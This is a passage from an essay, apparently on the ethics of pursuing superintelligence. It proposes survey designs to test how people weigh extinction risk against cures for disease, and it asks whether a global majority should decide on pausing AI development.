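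The researchers could then randomly vary the description of what superintelligence offers, as Schubert and colleagues varied the description of the future. Half the participants might read that only superintelligence can cure most diseases within 50 years, and the other half that ordinary research will do so. On a scale where success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, the second description might raise the value of the world without superintelligence from 50 to 80. People who reason according to the break-even formula should then accept a risk of only 20%, rather than 50%. If the two groups give nearly the same answers, the formula doesn't describe how people think, though it might still be good advice.

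Participants would also need to consider the same gamble without AI, such as a vaccine with a small chance of killing everyone. Someone who refuses both probably dislikes risking humanity for anything, while someone who refuses only AI may distrust the technology or the companies behind it. Another version could limit the danger to volunteers. If people accepted a 10% risk for themselves but refused to impose it on others, their refusal would be about consent rather than the value of the lives at risk.

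A survey should include enough people who are very poor, seriously ill or over 80 to compare them with everyone else. It should also state how many people are expected to die during any delay, because otherwise the delay seems to have no downside.

### Should the majority decide?

Haggstrom argues that developers need the consent of most of the world's people. American polls suggest they don't have it, but American adults are only about 3% of the world's population, and answering a poll is not the same as consenting or voting. People in Indonesia or Nigeria would bear the same risk of extinction as Americans, and some may need the cures more.

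Majority preference matters most in deciding whether a company may impose a risk on everyone else, but it can't establish how large the risk is or how quickly research will reduce it. These polls also don't settle how long a delay should last. The Australians supported delays of both ten and 50 years, and at today's death rate about 2.5 billion people would die during the extra 40 years.

A majority that chose to delay AI would owe something to the old and sick people it outvoted. It could, for instance, fund ordinary medical research and let narrow medical AI continue. People not yet born can't vote, and most of them would presumably want humanity to survive.

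Opinions may also change as people learn more, which gives a majority a reason to prefer a pause to a risk of extinction, because only the pause can be reversed. But ending the pause would come too late for people who died during it, so being able to reverse the policy is worth less to them than to everyone else.
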